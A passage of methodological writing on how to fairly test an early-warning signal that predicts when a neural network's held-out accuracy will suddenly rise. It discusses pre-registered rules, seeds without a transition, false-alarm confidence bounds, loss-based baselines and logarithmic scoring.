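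A fair test would begin with development runs, on which researchers may try any measure, threshold and window length. Before training anything else, they would write down one rule, such as "if the measure stays below 0.6 for three checkpoints, predict that held-out accuracy will begin to rise within 2,000 steps". The rule may use only data available when the prediction is made. Requiring several checkpoints delays the warning but prevents a single outlier or damaged file from triggering it.

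Researchers would then apply the signal to fresh seeds, including runs without a transition. Removing weight decay is a poor way to obtain such runs, since it changes the weights, gradients and loss from the start. A better way would be to find settings at which roughly half the seeds succeed within the training budget. Zhao and colleagues' addition models behaved much like this at many sizes. Because all the runs would share the same settings, a difference in settings could not explain a signal that separates the successes from the failures early.

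The number of runs without a transition determines how well the test can measure false alarms. If three such runs produce no alarm, the true false-alarm rate per run could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That limit falls to 26 percent with 10 alarm-free runs and to 5 percent with 60. Training 60 extra runs is practical for small arithmetic networks but not for a large language model, so researchers would have to show that a rule for large models works on small ones first, and then test it on whatever large runs become available.

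Researchers should also compare every alarm with simple baselines: a timer, a forecast from the training settings, and a forecast from the loss alone. The loss-based forecast should use the training and held-out losses, their slopes and their oscillations, and researchers should tune it on the same development runs as the alarm. Otherwise a complicated measure of the hidden states may perform better only because researchers put too little effort into the loss-based forecast.

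Researchers can then compare the forecasts using the same logarithmic loss as language models. In the earlier example, where a transition follows 1 percent of windows, always forecasting 1 percent gives an average loss of 0.056 nats. Forecasting 15 percent after an alarm and 0.1 percent otherwise lowers the average to 0.033, so an alarm that is usually wrong can still be informative. If the loss-based forecast also scored 0.033, the researchers would need to combine the two forecasts and check whether the score fell further on the fresh runs.
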